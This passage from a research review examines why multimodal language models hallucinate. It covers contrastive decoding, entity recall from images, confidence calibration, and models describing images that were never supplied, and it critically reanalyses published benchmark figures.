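If a growing text draws a model away from the picture, long chains of reasoning should make hallucination worse. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) compares eight multimodal reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models from which their developers built them. The reasoning models hallucinated more on all five benchmarks, at both 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. But they also differed from the originals in their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the length of the reasoning. (The effect of reinforcement learning on guessing is a separate subject, which comes later.)

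Vo and colleagues' results are more mixed. For o3, o4-mini and Grok-4, accuracy on altered pictures rose with the amount of reasoning, up to about 40%, and then declined. The share of familiar answers kept falling even after accuracy began to decline, whereas we would expect it to rise if longer text strengthened the prior. When o4-mini could use tools to crop and enlarge the picture, its accuracy continued to rise with the time it spent. This suggests that fresh visual evidence helps more than further text, though models may also reason longer on harder questions.

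### Subtracting the prior

If the prior causes errors, removing it from the prediction should correct them. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which Leng and colleagues introduced in 2023, attempts this without retraining. For each new word, the model makes one prediction from the original image v and another from a copy v′ covered in random noise. The noisy copy is supposed to leave the model with little except its prior, so VCD subtracts that prediction:

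score(w) = (1 + α) × logit(w | v, x) − α × logit(w | v′, x)

A logit is the raw score that a model gives a word before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Here x is the text so far, and α, usually set to 1, controls the strength of the subtraction. For a photograph of a five-legged dog, with invented numbers and only two possible answers, the calculation looks like this:

| | "four" | "five" |
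| --- | --- | --- |
| Logit with the original image | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Logit with the noisy image | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Score after subtraction | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Probability before | 62% | 38% |
| Probability after | 27% | 73% |

The noise hides the extra leg and strengthens the familiar answer. Subtracting the noisy prediction then moves "five" ahead.

Subtraction can also promote absurd words that score very low with the noisy image. VCD's plausibility rule therefore discards any word whose probability with the original image is less than a set fraction, usually a tenth, of the most likely word's probability.

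VCD improved scores on POPE, but Yin and colleagues argue that the improvement had nothing to do with hallucination. On POPE's random set, LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to 39.2% of questions with the original images and 28.2% with the noisy ones. Failing to find a chair in a noisy picture is reasonable, but it means that VCD subtracts a leaning towards "no" and pushes the model towards "yes". Since LLaVA already said "no" too often, this can raise its accuracy. Calculating the false "yes" rates from Yin and colleagues' figures, as before, shows the cost:

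| Absent objects | Accuracy without VCD | Accuracy with VCD | False "yes" without VCD | False "yes" with VCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 87.1% | 88.6% | 2.1% | 7.8% |
| Common | 85.8% | 86.2% | 4.6% | 12.6% |
| Adversarial | 83.6% | 81.9% | 9.0% | 21.2% |

A method for reducing hallucination made this model report absent objects more than twice as often, even where its accuracy improved. Yin and colleagues got similar gains in accuracy from methods that do not address hallucination. Adding an instruction to answer "yes" if possible raised accuracy on the random set to 87.6%. Choosing "yes" whenever the two answers had similar probabilities raised it to 89.6%, higher than with VCD.

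The plausibility rule explains another part of the gains. Many evaluations sample a model's answer at random according to its probabilities. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, the correct answer "no" had a probability of 91.2% and "yes" had 8.8%, so sampling would give the wrong answer about one time in eleven. With a threshold of one tenth of the highest probability, the rule discards anything below 9.12%, so the model always answers "no", just as it would under greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely word. On another set of photographs, the rule alone matched VCD to within 0.1 points on the common and adversarial questions for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. On the random questions, it accounted for 1.6 points of VCD's 2.8-point gain.

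Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) examined the same model's internal layers in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. A probe could detect whether an object was present from the eighth layer onwards, but VCD's adjustment used almost none of this information. It pushed 96.5% of false "yes" answers further towards "yes". Adding one fixed number to the "yes" score for every question, regardless of the image, produced higher accuracy than VCD or two related methods.

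The same problem appeared in written descriptions. With ordinary sampling, 57.4% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions mentioned at least one absent object. VCD reduced this to 57.2%, the plausibility rule alone to 53.4%, and greedy decoding to 50.0%. When Bendre and colleagues replaced VCD's adjustment with random numbers of similar size, the figure was 51.4%. Their internal analysis covers only one small model, but greedy decoding also did best on Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.

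VCD's early success therefore provides little support for the language-prior explanation. Its failure doesn't refute the explanation either, because a noisy image is a poor way to isolate the prior. The model can still recognize many of the objects in the noisy image, and the noise changes how it answers yes-or-no questions.

### Training with misleading text

A different intervention makes the prior unhelpful during training. In *PerturboLLaVA*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write misleading passages for about 160,000 visual questions in LLaVA-1.5's training data. One picture shows a dog on a motorcycle, and the question is who is sitting on it. The passage explains that motorcycles are designed for human riders. It goes between the picture and the question, but the target answer is still "a dog". A model that follows the passage gets a high loss, so training favours using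 the picture.

Chen, Liu and colleagues also trained a version with random, irrelevant passages as a control:

| Measure | No added text | Random text | Misleading text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Details in descriptions that were correct | 53.3% | 57.1% | 59.5% |
| Reference details that descriptions covered | 45.8% | 45.6% | 46.5% |
| Descriptions that named an absent object | 54.2% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
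| Description length (no added text = 100) | 100 | 99 | 89 |
| Score on MMBench, a general test | 67.3 | 67.4 | 68.9 |

The random passages produced more than half of the improvement in correct details, so much of that gain came from coping with distracting text of any kind. VCD also reached 58.8% on this measure in the same study, which is another reason not to treat it as direct evidence about the prior. The 18.1-point fall in descriptions that named an absent object is more informative, because random text produced only 1.8 points of it, which suggests that the content of the misleading passages mattered.

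Descriptions became 11% shorter, which may explain some of the fall in hallucinations, since these tend to come late in a description. But the descriptions covered slightly more of the reference details than before. Yanuka and colleagues' LLaVA model lost about a third of its coverage when they trained it on simplified captions. In the versions described above, the prompt warned the model about the added text. A stronger version of the method left out this warning. Only 32.3% of its descriptions named an absent object, but length fell to 78 and the MMBench score to 66.5, below the original model's.

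Chen, Liu and colleagues call over-reliance on the language prior the root cause of hallucination. Their experiment supports a weaker conclusion, that training against misleading text reduces one common type of false statement in one model. Scores on questions with definite answers rose only slightly, by 1.6 points on MMBench and 0.6 on HallusionBench, a test of visual illusions and misleading expectations. Some of the improvement may come from the model learning to distrust text that precedes a question, but its descriptions also improved when the prompt contained no such text. Vo and colleagues' altered pictures, which appeared after this work, would be a more direct test, since a model that relies less on its expectations should be better at counting the fifth leg.

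## Facts the model lacks or cannot retrieve from a picture

Counting an animal's legs requires nothing beyond the picture. People also ask questions whose answers no photograph contains, such as where the rare wader spends the winter. To answer, a model has to recognise the bird and then recall a fact about it, which makes this a "two-hop" question. Leaving aside lucky guesses, the chance of a correct answer is:

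P(correct) = P(recognises the bird) × P(recalls the fact | recognises the bird)

A hypothetical model that recognises 40% of birds and recalls the fact for half of those gets 20% of the questions right. Recognition fails when the model cannot make out the bird's features or never learned which name goes with them, as may have happened with LLaVA and dog breeds. Recall fails when the model never learned the fact. Even a model that can name the bird in the photograph, and knows where it winters when the question names it, may answer wrongly when given only the photograph.

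### The same question with a name and with a picture

Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, measured how often this happens. They collected 15,395 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, paintings and logos, and wrote questions about them from the Wikidata database. They first asked each model to name the subject of each picture and kept only the subjects it named correctly. They then asked each question once with the subject's name and once with the picture instead, for example about the spouse of Robin Williams and about the spouse of the person in the picture.

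| Model | Subjects recognised | Accuracy with the name | Accuracy with the picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 925 | 45.3% | 27.6% |
| LLaVA-MORE with a CLIP encoder | 844 | 37.8% | 21.6% |
| LLaVA-MORE with a SigLIP encoder | 660 | 37.7% | 20.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 34 billion parameters | 1,286 | 65.6% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 3,143 | 47.6% | 43.3% |

Even Qwen2-VL recognised only about a fifth of the subjects, so recognition was the more common point of failure. But every model also lost 4 to 18 points of accuracy on subjects it did recognise. The rows are not directly comparable, because each model answered questions about its own set of subjects. When asked for someone's spouse or parent, the models often gave the name of the person in the picture, as if they had stopped after identifying the person. Occasionally the picture helped. For example, a French national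 team shirt indicates which language an athlete speaks.

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, ran a similar test on 14 models, again discarding pictures that a model misidentified. They compared each vision-language model with the language model it was built on, using 1,000 questions. Eleven of the 14 did worse with pictures. Accuracy fell from 44% to 28% for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 but only from 77% to 73% for GPT-4o. Two Gemma 3 models showed no gap, and the largest Qwen2.5-VL did slightly better with pictures. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

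This comparison has a weakness, since training a language model to use images also changes the model, which may forget facts. Cohen and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the same model both versions of the question, and LLaVA-1.5 still lost 18 points.

### Recognition that comes too late

The leading explanation is that a model can identify the subject of a picture too late to recall facts about it. A language model passes its vectors through a stack of layers (32 in the smaller LLaVA-1.5), and research on text-only models has traced much of factual recall to the early ones. When these layers receive the words "Perito Moreno Glacier", they add associated information, such as "Argentina", which later layers carry to the end of the question, where the answer begins. A photograph of the glacier arrives as vectors that do not resemble those of its name. If the model identifies the glacier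 only in the middle layers, the vectors have already passed the layers that would have added the country.

*Hopping Too Late* (2024) proposed this explanation for two-hop questions in text-only models. Its main evidence came from back-patching, an intervention that copies a vector from a later layer into an earlier one so that the lookup can run again. The model then often gave the correct answer.

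Venhoff and colleagues tested the idea on images in three ways:

1. They added noise to the name or the picture and estimated which layers mattered most for the answer. In text-only models, these were early layers at the name and later layers at the end of the question. Three LLaVA models given pictures used only the later group. Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL, which had little or no gap, used both.
2. They trained probes to identify the pictured object from the vectors of the words in the question. For the LLaVA models, the probes did poorly in early layers and improved sharply from the middle onwards. For Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL, they did well throughout.
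3. For each LLaVA model, they took 100 questions that it had answered wrongly and its text-only counterpart correctly. They then copied the early layers' output for the name from the text-only model into LLaVA. This corrected 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% when they copied the output to random positions.

The third result is the strongest because it comes from an intervention, but it doesn't fully establish the timing explanation. The copied vectors may contain the fact itself, already retrieved by another model. The experiment therefore shows that LLaVA's early layers lack the information in those vectors, but it doesn't show that LLaVA would have retrieved the fact if it had recognised the subject sooner. Back-patching tests timing more directly because it uses only LLaVA's own vectors, and it corrected just 13% of the answers.

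In one experiment, Cohen and colleagues prevented roughly the first 20 layers of LLaVA's language model from updating the image vectors. The version with a SigLIP encoder could still name almost half of the subjects it normally recognised, so for those subjects, the identity was already available in the vectors when they entered the language model.

If late recognition causes the gap, the gap should be smaller for subjects that a model can identify from its earliest layers. It was slightly larger for these subjects, at 18.2 points compared with 15.4 for the CLIP version and 18.3 compared with 17.0 for the SigLIP version. But the models were also more accurate on these subjects when given the name, so their accuracy had further to fall. As a share of accuracy with the name, the loss was slightly smaller for early-identified subjects than for the others, at 41% compared with 45% in the CLIP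 version and 44% compared with 50% in the SigLIP version.

The results may be compatible if the delay lies in moving the information from the image vectors to the words of the question. When Cohen and colleagues replaced one subject's image vectors with another's partway through the smaller LLaVA-1.5, the model always named the new subject if the replacement came at layer 14 or earlier. It went back to naming the original only when the replacement came at about layer 20. The subject's identity therefore seems to reach the words of the question mainly in the middle layers, even if the image vectors contained it earlier. Venhoff and colleagues probed the words of the question, so their results are consistent with either late transfer or late recognition.

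Asking a model to reason step by step can get around either delay. Once the model has written "Perito Moreno Glacier", the name passes through every layer as text. This prompt raised Pixtral-12B's accuracy on picture questions from 36% to 48%, while text-only accuracy rose only from 41% to 45%. The larger LLaVA-1.5 gained nine points, but the smaller one lost a point. Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters gained 15 points despite starting with a gap of only two points, so written reasoning must help in other ways too.

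Early recognition also does not guarantee recall. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier studies in which text-only models correctly retrieved the intermediate entity, but their higher layers often failed to use it.

### Whether models know when they don't know

A model that could detect when recognition or recall had failed could decline to answer or look the fact up. *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?* (Ding, Ni and Bi, 2025) compares three ways of measuring how confident Qwen2.5-VL, DeepSeek-VL2 and LLaVA-1.5 are in their answers. The first uses the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer. The second samples ten more answers and checks how many agree with the original, much like the repeated sampling used to build Wang and colleagues' refusal dataset, Visual-Idk. Both methods need a threshold, which Ding and colleagues set using separate questions.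 The third asks the model whether it is certain.

They then compared the vision-language models with their text-only counterparts on matched questions. A text question might be about how many humans have landed on Mars, while the picture version shows Mars and calls it "this planet". The table gives the results when models stated their confidence along with their answer. The last two columns are calculated from Ding and colleagues' figures.

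| Model and input | Correct | Wrong but certain | Correct when certain | Correct when uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL, picture | 18.5% | 13.5% | 38% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5, text | 28.5% | 9.9% | 53% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-VL2, picture | 14.6% | 20.7% | 2% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-MoE, text | 22.5% | 63.8% | 24% | 15% |
| LLaVA-1.5, picture | 8.8% | 44.4% | 13% | 4% |
| Vicuna-1.5, text | 14.1% | 84.8% | 14% | too few answers |

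Ding and colleagues conclude that visual input lowers both accuracy and overconfidence. They measure overconfidence as the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly but with certainty. Accuracy fell in all three pairs. Overconfidence fell by more than 40 points in two pairs but rose slightly for Qwen. It fell for Qwen too when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning or an explanation.

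The text-only and multimodal models are also different models, so Ding and colleagues gave both kinds of question to Qwen2.5-VL and DeepSeek-VL2. Qwen2.5-VL was about as overconfident with pictures (13.5%) as with text (14.1%), while DeepSeek-VL2 was less overconfident with pictures (20.7%) than with text (32.0%). When the researchers printed the question inside the picture, overconfidence rose to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-VL and 56.5% for DeepSeek-VL2, so an image alone doesn't make a model cautious.

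Lower overconfidence doesn't show better self-knowledge either. Ding and colleagues' main score, alignment, is the share of questions on which a model is either certain and right or uncertain and wrong. Since most answers were wrong, a model could score well by always expressing uncertainty. At the accuracies in the table, this would give Qwen2.5-VL 81.5% and LLaVA-1.5 91.2%, compared with their actual scores of 76.2% and 53.4%.

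DeepSeek-VL2's stated confidence was a misleading guide to when it should refuse. It was right on about 2% of the picture questions where it claimed certainty and 18% of those where it didn't. Refusing whenever it didn't claim certainty would have discarded nearly all of its correct answers and kept mostly wrong ones. Qwen2.5-VL's stated confidence was more informative, but even its certain answers were usually wrong.

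DeepSeek-VL2 and LLaVA-1.5 had higher alignment on the other two measures, at 79% to 90% on this dataset, but a model that always expressed doubt would score higher still at the accuracies in the table. When Qwen2.5-VL judged its own answer in a separate turn, its overconfidence rose from 13.5% to 67.1%. Its internal activations might contain better signs of not knowing, but a model's stated certainty is a weak basis for refusal in these experiments.

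### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Training a model on facts it lacks can make it hallucinate more. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using PaLM 2-S and text questions only. They asked the model each question with ten different prompts, and for each prompt they took its most likely answer and 16 sampled answers. They counted a fact as unknown if none of these answers was correct. They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

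The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped after five to ten passes through the data, it had learned few of them, and they did little harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions had fallen. The more unknown facts the training set contained, the larger the fall. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the relationship with a linear equation:

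accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the shares of the training set that are known examples the model has learned and unknown examples it has learned. If half of the examples are unknown, the equation predicts 40.6% accuracy when the model has learned only the known half and 36.4% when it has learned both halves.

Training on unknown facts also made the model less accurate on facts it had reliably got right before. After brief training on unknown facts alone, it correctly answered 95.6% of questions about these facts. After 50 passes, it correctly answered 55.8%. Equally long training on facts that the model sometimes got right left its accuracy at 97.5%, so the length of training did not cause the drop. In this experiment, "hallucination" means a wrong answer to a test question, and the model had no option to decline.

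One possible explanation is that the model gives newly learned answers to questions they don't fit. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that fine-tuning makes the new answers more probable even in unrelated contexts. Another possible explanation is that the model learns a general habit of giving answers it has no basis for.

Yanuka and colleagues' captioning experiment offers little support for extending Gekhman and colleagues' result to images, because removing details at random worked almost as well. A closer multimodal test would vary recognition and knowledge separately. An example that pairs a photograph of the wader with its wintering grounds could be unfamiliar because the model lacks the fact or because it doesn't recognise the bird. In the second case, training would reward the model for stating facts about a bird it cannot identify,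 even if it can state those facts when given the bird's name.

For text-only models, the advice is to leave unknown facts out of the training data or stop training early. Facts the model only sometimes gets right can still be worth keeping, since training on them produced 43.6% accuracy overall, compared with 40.5% for training on facts it always got right.

### When the facts are there but the reasoning fails

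A medical study suggests that missing knowledge is not the main cause of hallucinations. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), physicians attributed 64% to 72% of the remaining hallucinations to faulty reasoning rather than missing knowledge. If they are right, teaching these models more medicine would not fix most of their errors.

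The tasks probably contributed to this result, however. The models had to put events in order, interpret laboratory results and suggest diagnoses from *New England Journal of Medicine* case reports, and the physicians assessed their answers. The reports supplied many of the facts, so there was more room for reasoning errors than in a question about where a bird winters. The physicians also saw only what the models wrote. In one case, a model reported an irregular pulse that was not in the patient's emergency department findings. A reader can tell that this is false, but not whether the model misread the report, drew a bad inference or filled a gap with something typical. A scoping review, *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, also urges caution because the figure comes from a single study and dataset.

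Kim and colleagues also found that general-purpose models hallucinated less than medically trained ones on Med-HALT, a test of medical questions in text. This fits the view that knowledge alone is not enough to prevent hallucination. But the medical models, such as MedAlpaca and PMC-LLaMA, were built on older Llama models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of medical training.

### What retrieval can repair

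Retrieval supplies facts without further training, by searching a database or the web and adding the results to the model's context. It mainly helps with recall. In the invented example at the start of this section, a perfect reference book would raise accuracy from 20% to 40%, because the model recognises only 40% of the birds. If the model mistakes the rare wader for a dunlin and searches for "dunlin", it will find accurate information about the wrong bird. The answer may then look better supported than before because it has a source.

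An image search could help with recognition by finding similar photographs with names attached. *CrossModalQA* (2026), a benchmark for multimodal retrieval, treats getting from an image to the entity it shows as a separate step. Finding the glacier's country then takes two steps, from the photograph to the glacier's name and from the name to Argentina. A search result that contains the name might also help a model that recognises the subject too late, for the same reason that writing the name seems to help. But a search cannot recover letters the model cannot read on the bird's ring unless someone has published them elsewhere.

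The model also has to use the facts it retrieves. In Kim and colleagues' Med-HALT experiments, web search helped some models, and the best performer, Gemini 2.0 Thinking, did especially well with it. Retrieval from a medical knowledge graph worked less well when a model had difficulty reconciling the results with what it had already learned. The questions were in text, so the models did not first have to identify anything in a picture.

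Searching for every question is slow and expensive, so Ding and colleagues suggest searching only when the model lacks the answer. That requires a reliable sign that it lacks the answer. If DeepSeek-VL2 had searched only when it expressed uncertainty, it would have skipped the search on about 21% of the picture questions, and it answered almost all of those wrongly.

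## Answers about images that were never supplied

A missing image should be the easiest gap for a model to detect. If a user asks for the species of a bird but the photograph never arrives, the language model receives the question without any image vectors. It needs no knowledge of birds to respond correctly. If it describes plumage anyway, a weak encoder or a lossy connector cannot be the cause, because there was no image to process.

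In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran this test on commercial models. They define a mirage as an answer that describes, without any sign of doubt, visual content nobody supplied. They reserve "hallucination" for false details about an input that exists. Under the broader definition of hallucination as anything the input does not support, a mirage is a hallucination even when the answer is correct.

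### Two hundred questions and no pictures

Asadi and colleagues built a benchmark called Phantom-0 from 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories, on subjects such as chest X-rays, birds, licence plates and floor plans. They sent the questions as plain text, with no images. If a question could also make sense without a picture, they added "Answer based on the image." GPT-5 then checked each response for uncertainty or any mention of a missing image, and the researchers counted all other responses as mirages.

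Every model tested, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages (descriptions of images that were never supplied) more than 60% of the time on average. When asked to identify the bird in a missing photograph, Gemini 3 Pro named a red-shouldered hawk and described the rusty bars across its chest. For other missing images, it read out a Texas number plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. The invented details varied between models. For the same missing microscope slide, GPT-5 reported kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle.

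The wording of the prompt strongly affected how often models answered as if they had seen an image. An instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, which is common in evaluations, raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. Stating that there was one attachment also raised the rates sharply. Models noticed the missing image more often in the companies' own chat interfaces than through the programming interface, but the statement about the attachment seemed to remove that difference. These higher rates are harder to interpret than the original 60%, because a model that accepts a false statement from the user may be deferring to the user.

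Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image without supplying the images, 200 times for each kind. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them. Frequent answers included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If an upload failed unnoticed, a patient could get an urgent warning about a scan that the model never received.

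This result is weaker evidence of a general bias towards disease than it may appear. It comes from one model, and the prompt claimed that an image was attached and asked for a "final diagnosis". It also compares diagnoses of disease with answers of "normal" or no diagnosis, not with how often such images show disease in real patients. Doctors often order pathology slides because they already suspect disease. When asked whether a missing chest X-ray showed anything abnormal, GPT-5 reported that the lungs were clear.

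### Benchmark scores without the images

The same researchers removed the images from six established benchmarks and tested four models. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with images, and medical benchmarks were at the upper end of that range.

That ratio includes correct answers that guessing alone would produce. On a yes-or-no test, a model that scores 80% with images and 60% without them keeps 75% of its accuracy but only a third of its advantage over guessing. The table uses Asadi and colleagues' counts of correct answers on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 medical questions with five options each. The last column corrects for guessing by subtracting 20 percentage points, the score expected from chance, from both scores before taking the ratio.

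| Model | Accuracy without images | Accuracy with images | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |

The text of these questions still helps considerably, but Gemini 3 Pro clearly gains from the images. Its gain of 39.9 points is larger than its score without them, which contradicts the paper's claim that accuracy without images exceeded the gain for every model and benchmark. The prompt also required the models to choose exactly one option, so the scores without images measure how well a model can answer from the text alone. They don't show that it failed to notice the missing image.

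Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat the leading multimodal models and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. The benchmark's questions must contain patterns that give away many of the answers, perhaps in their wording or in how common each finding is.

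The proposed remedy, B-Clean, discards every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. It removed about three quarters of the questions in each of three benchmarks. Some of those removals are due to chance. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions, so the filter also discards questions that do require the image.

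After filtering, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images on MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with five answer options, fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing on the remaining questions. This suggests that GPT-5.1 often gave the same wrong answer with the image as without it, so text probably shaped its answers even when it had the image.

### Guessing openly

If a model answers without an image because the text makes one option likely, telling it that the image is missing should not change which option is likely. Asadi and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks. In one condition, they left out the image without telling the model. In the other, they told the model that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess and a reason.

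The model was less accurate on all three benchmarks when it was told the image was missing and asked to guess than when the image was silently left out. On MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level subjects, it scored higher without the warning in 23 subjects, higher with it in five, and the same in two. The researchers infer that the model has two ways of working, in which it reasons cautiously from the question when asked to guess, but also uses hidden patterns in the benchmark when it answers as though an image exists.

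The difference is probably real, but the experiment doesn't fully support the explanation. The extra instruction changed several things at once, including what the model had to write, and the experiment tested only one model. A useful control would tell the model that the image is missing, then ask it to describe the image that most likely accompanied the question before answering. If that restored the lost accuracy, the description itself would account for some of the difference. For benchmark designers, the result means that asking a model to guess can underestimate how many questions it can answer from text.

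### Later models, and blank or wrong images

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) repeated the missing-image test on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and two open models, using 4,751 questions from ten existing benchmarks. The table gives averages over the five models for some of these benchmarks.

| Questions | Answered without the image | Mentioned the missing image | Accuracy gained from the image |
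| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text in photographs | 33% | 49% | 75 points |
| Scanned documents | 39% | 43% | 77 points |
| Chest radiographs | 48% | 36% | 36 points |
| Medical questions (MedXpertQA-MM) | 80% | 3% | 1 point |
| Microscopy (MicroVQA) | 86% | 0% | 3 points |

The remaining replies were empty, mostly because GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 79% of the questions. An empty reply is not a refusal, so these results provide little information about GPT-5.5. Most models were also limited to 128 tokens per answer, which may explain why adding the image raised scores on MedXpertQA-MM by only one point. Asadi and colleagues' models, which had room to reason, gained between 17 and 40 points from the image on the same benchmark.

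Models may be more likely to answer when a question lists options, which could explain why they seem to recognise when they need the image. The last two rows contain only multiple-choice questions, while most questions about documents and text in photographs have no options. Among multiple-choice questions alone, how much the image helped was almost unrelated to how often models answered without it (a correlation of −0.07).

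Ahmed and colleagues also tested ten open models with black images, wrong images of the same kind (such as another patient's X-ray) and unrelated images. Between 45% and 88% of the responses were mirages. Within the Qwen2.5-VL family, the rate fell with size, from 45.0% at 7 billion parameters to 38.6% at 32 billion and 28.1% at 72 billion. On a development set, telling the smallest model to answer directly raised its rate from 44.7% to 89.9%. Such prompts are common in mirage research. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), for instance, tells models to give no explanation and, where there are options, to answer with only a letter, which leaves them little room to mention a problem with the image.

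Automatic judges add another uncertainty. In a sample from Ahmed and colleagues' development set, people confirmed only about 48% of the mirages flagged by a judge using Asadi and colleagues' instructions. That judge receives only the response, so it cannot detect when the model has accurately described a wrong image. The study's main judge also received a caption of the image, and people confirmed about 60% of the mirages it flagged. The rates for blank and wrong images are therefore probably too high. Phantom-0 has no wrong images, so the judging error there may be smaller.

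When an image is supplied but degraded, poor perception is again a possible cause. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) reports how often the medical model MedGemma kept answering as noise or blur made images unreadable, counting only cases it had answered correctly from the originals. At the level of damage the study treats as the breaking point, MedGemma still answered 64.8% of the questions about noisy retinal photographs but only 16.0% of those about blurred ones. It answered every question about one set of skin lesions. The figure for blurred retinal photographs ranged from 92.6% to 16.0% depending on a confidence threshold in the analysis, so the exact rates mean little unless the threshold is known.

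### How much a model loses by ignoring the image

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the way developers train these models. Their first proposition asks how much a model would lose by never using the image. Standard training minimises the average of −log P(answer | image, question). The lowest value any model can reach is H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty about the answer A that remains for someone who has both the question Q and the image V. A model that ignores the image can reach H(A | Q) at best. The difference between the two is the mutual information:

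I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

This is how much the image tells the model about the answer once it has the question. Suppose there are two possible answers and the image always settles which one is correct. A model that uses the image perfectly then has a loss of zero. A model that ignores the image does best by giving each answer the probability that the text suggests. In bits, its loss is:

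| Probability of the likelier answer, from text | Loss when that answer is correct | Loss when the other is correct | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.08 |

In the second row, the average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. At 99%, using the image lowers the average loss by only 0.08 bits. If the text determines most answers in the training data, a model that ignores the image can therefore score almost as well as one that uses it.

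The mathematics is correct, but the small difference in loss favours the model that uses the image. Ahmed and colleagues' claim that more training or more data of the same kind cannot separate the two models is true only if one treats losses within some fixed tolerance as equal. With enough data, even a difference of 0.08 bits is measurable, and it comes from rare examples with very large losses, which could teach a model to use the image. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the proposition does not show that training selects the model that ignores the image.

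One proposed explanation is that the language model has already trained extensively on text, so it quickly gets most answers right during multimodal training, and the small errors that remain give the visual parts little to learn from. This is plausible and would fit Fu and colleagues' finding that models fail to use detail available in the encoder's vectors, though that finding does not show how the failure arose. One could test the explanation directly by training the same model on data in which the text predicts the answer to different degrees, then measuring how much its answers depend on the image.

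The proposition also concerns a more extreme model than those that produce mirages in practice. A model that never uses images will certainly answer when one is missing, because images never affect its answers. But models that rely on images when they are supplied can evidently still invent them when they aren't. Gemini 3 Pro gained about 40 points from the images in MedXpertQA-MM. Images also help a great deal with scanned documents, yet the five later models still answered 39% of those questions without them.

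### What training leaves open

If every training example includes an image that fits the question, the loss does not depend on how the model responds to a missing or wrong image. Asked about a bird in a missing photo, one model could decline and another could invent a bird, yet both would have the same loss if they behaved identically on the training examples. Training on normal examples may still influence the response, because the same parameters produce it, but it never directly rewards declining.

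This leaves open what the model will do. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that it imagines the images that usually accompany such a question and averages its answers over them:

P(answer | question, no image) = Σ P(answer | question, image) × P(image | question)

The sum runs over possible images, and the last term is the probability the model assigns to each. Suppose that questions about "the celestial object in this image" come with a picture of the Moon 60% of the time, Saturn 25% and Mars 15%. With no image supplied, the model would then answer "the Moon" 60% of the time. Ahmed and colleagues then approximate the sum using only the most likely image, which would make the model answer "the Moon" every time. Gemini 3 Pro gave a range of diagnoses across 200 attempts at each missing medical image, which fits the full sum better than the approximation.

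The proposal may also explain the serious diagnoses. People tend to publish medical images that show something noteworthy, so a model's training images would show disease more often than a typical clinic sees it. Testing this would require comparing how often a model invents each diagnosis with how often that diagnosis appears in its training data, which outsiders cannot do for Gemini.

How well the argument applies depends on what the training data contain. Ahmed and colleagues themselves cite two public datasets with related examples. VizWiz includes unanswerable questions about photographs, and LRV-Instruction includes questions about absent objects. Developers may also have their own examples with missing images, and OpenAI has tested its models on such cases.

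Text-only pretraining could matter even more. Web pages contain many captions, quizzes and medical reports about pictures. A dataset that keeps only the text would train a language model to continue them without the pictures, giving it direct practice at answering questions about images it never received. None of the studies described here tested this, but it would explain mirages without assuming that the model imagines an image.

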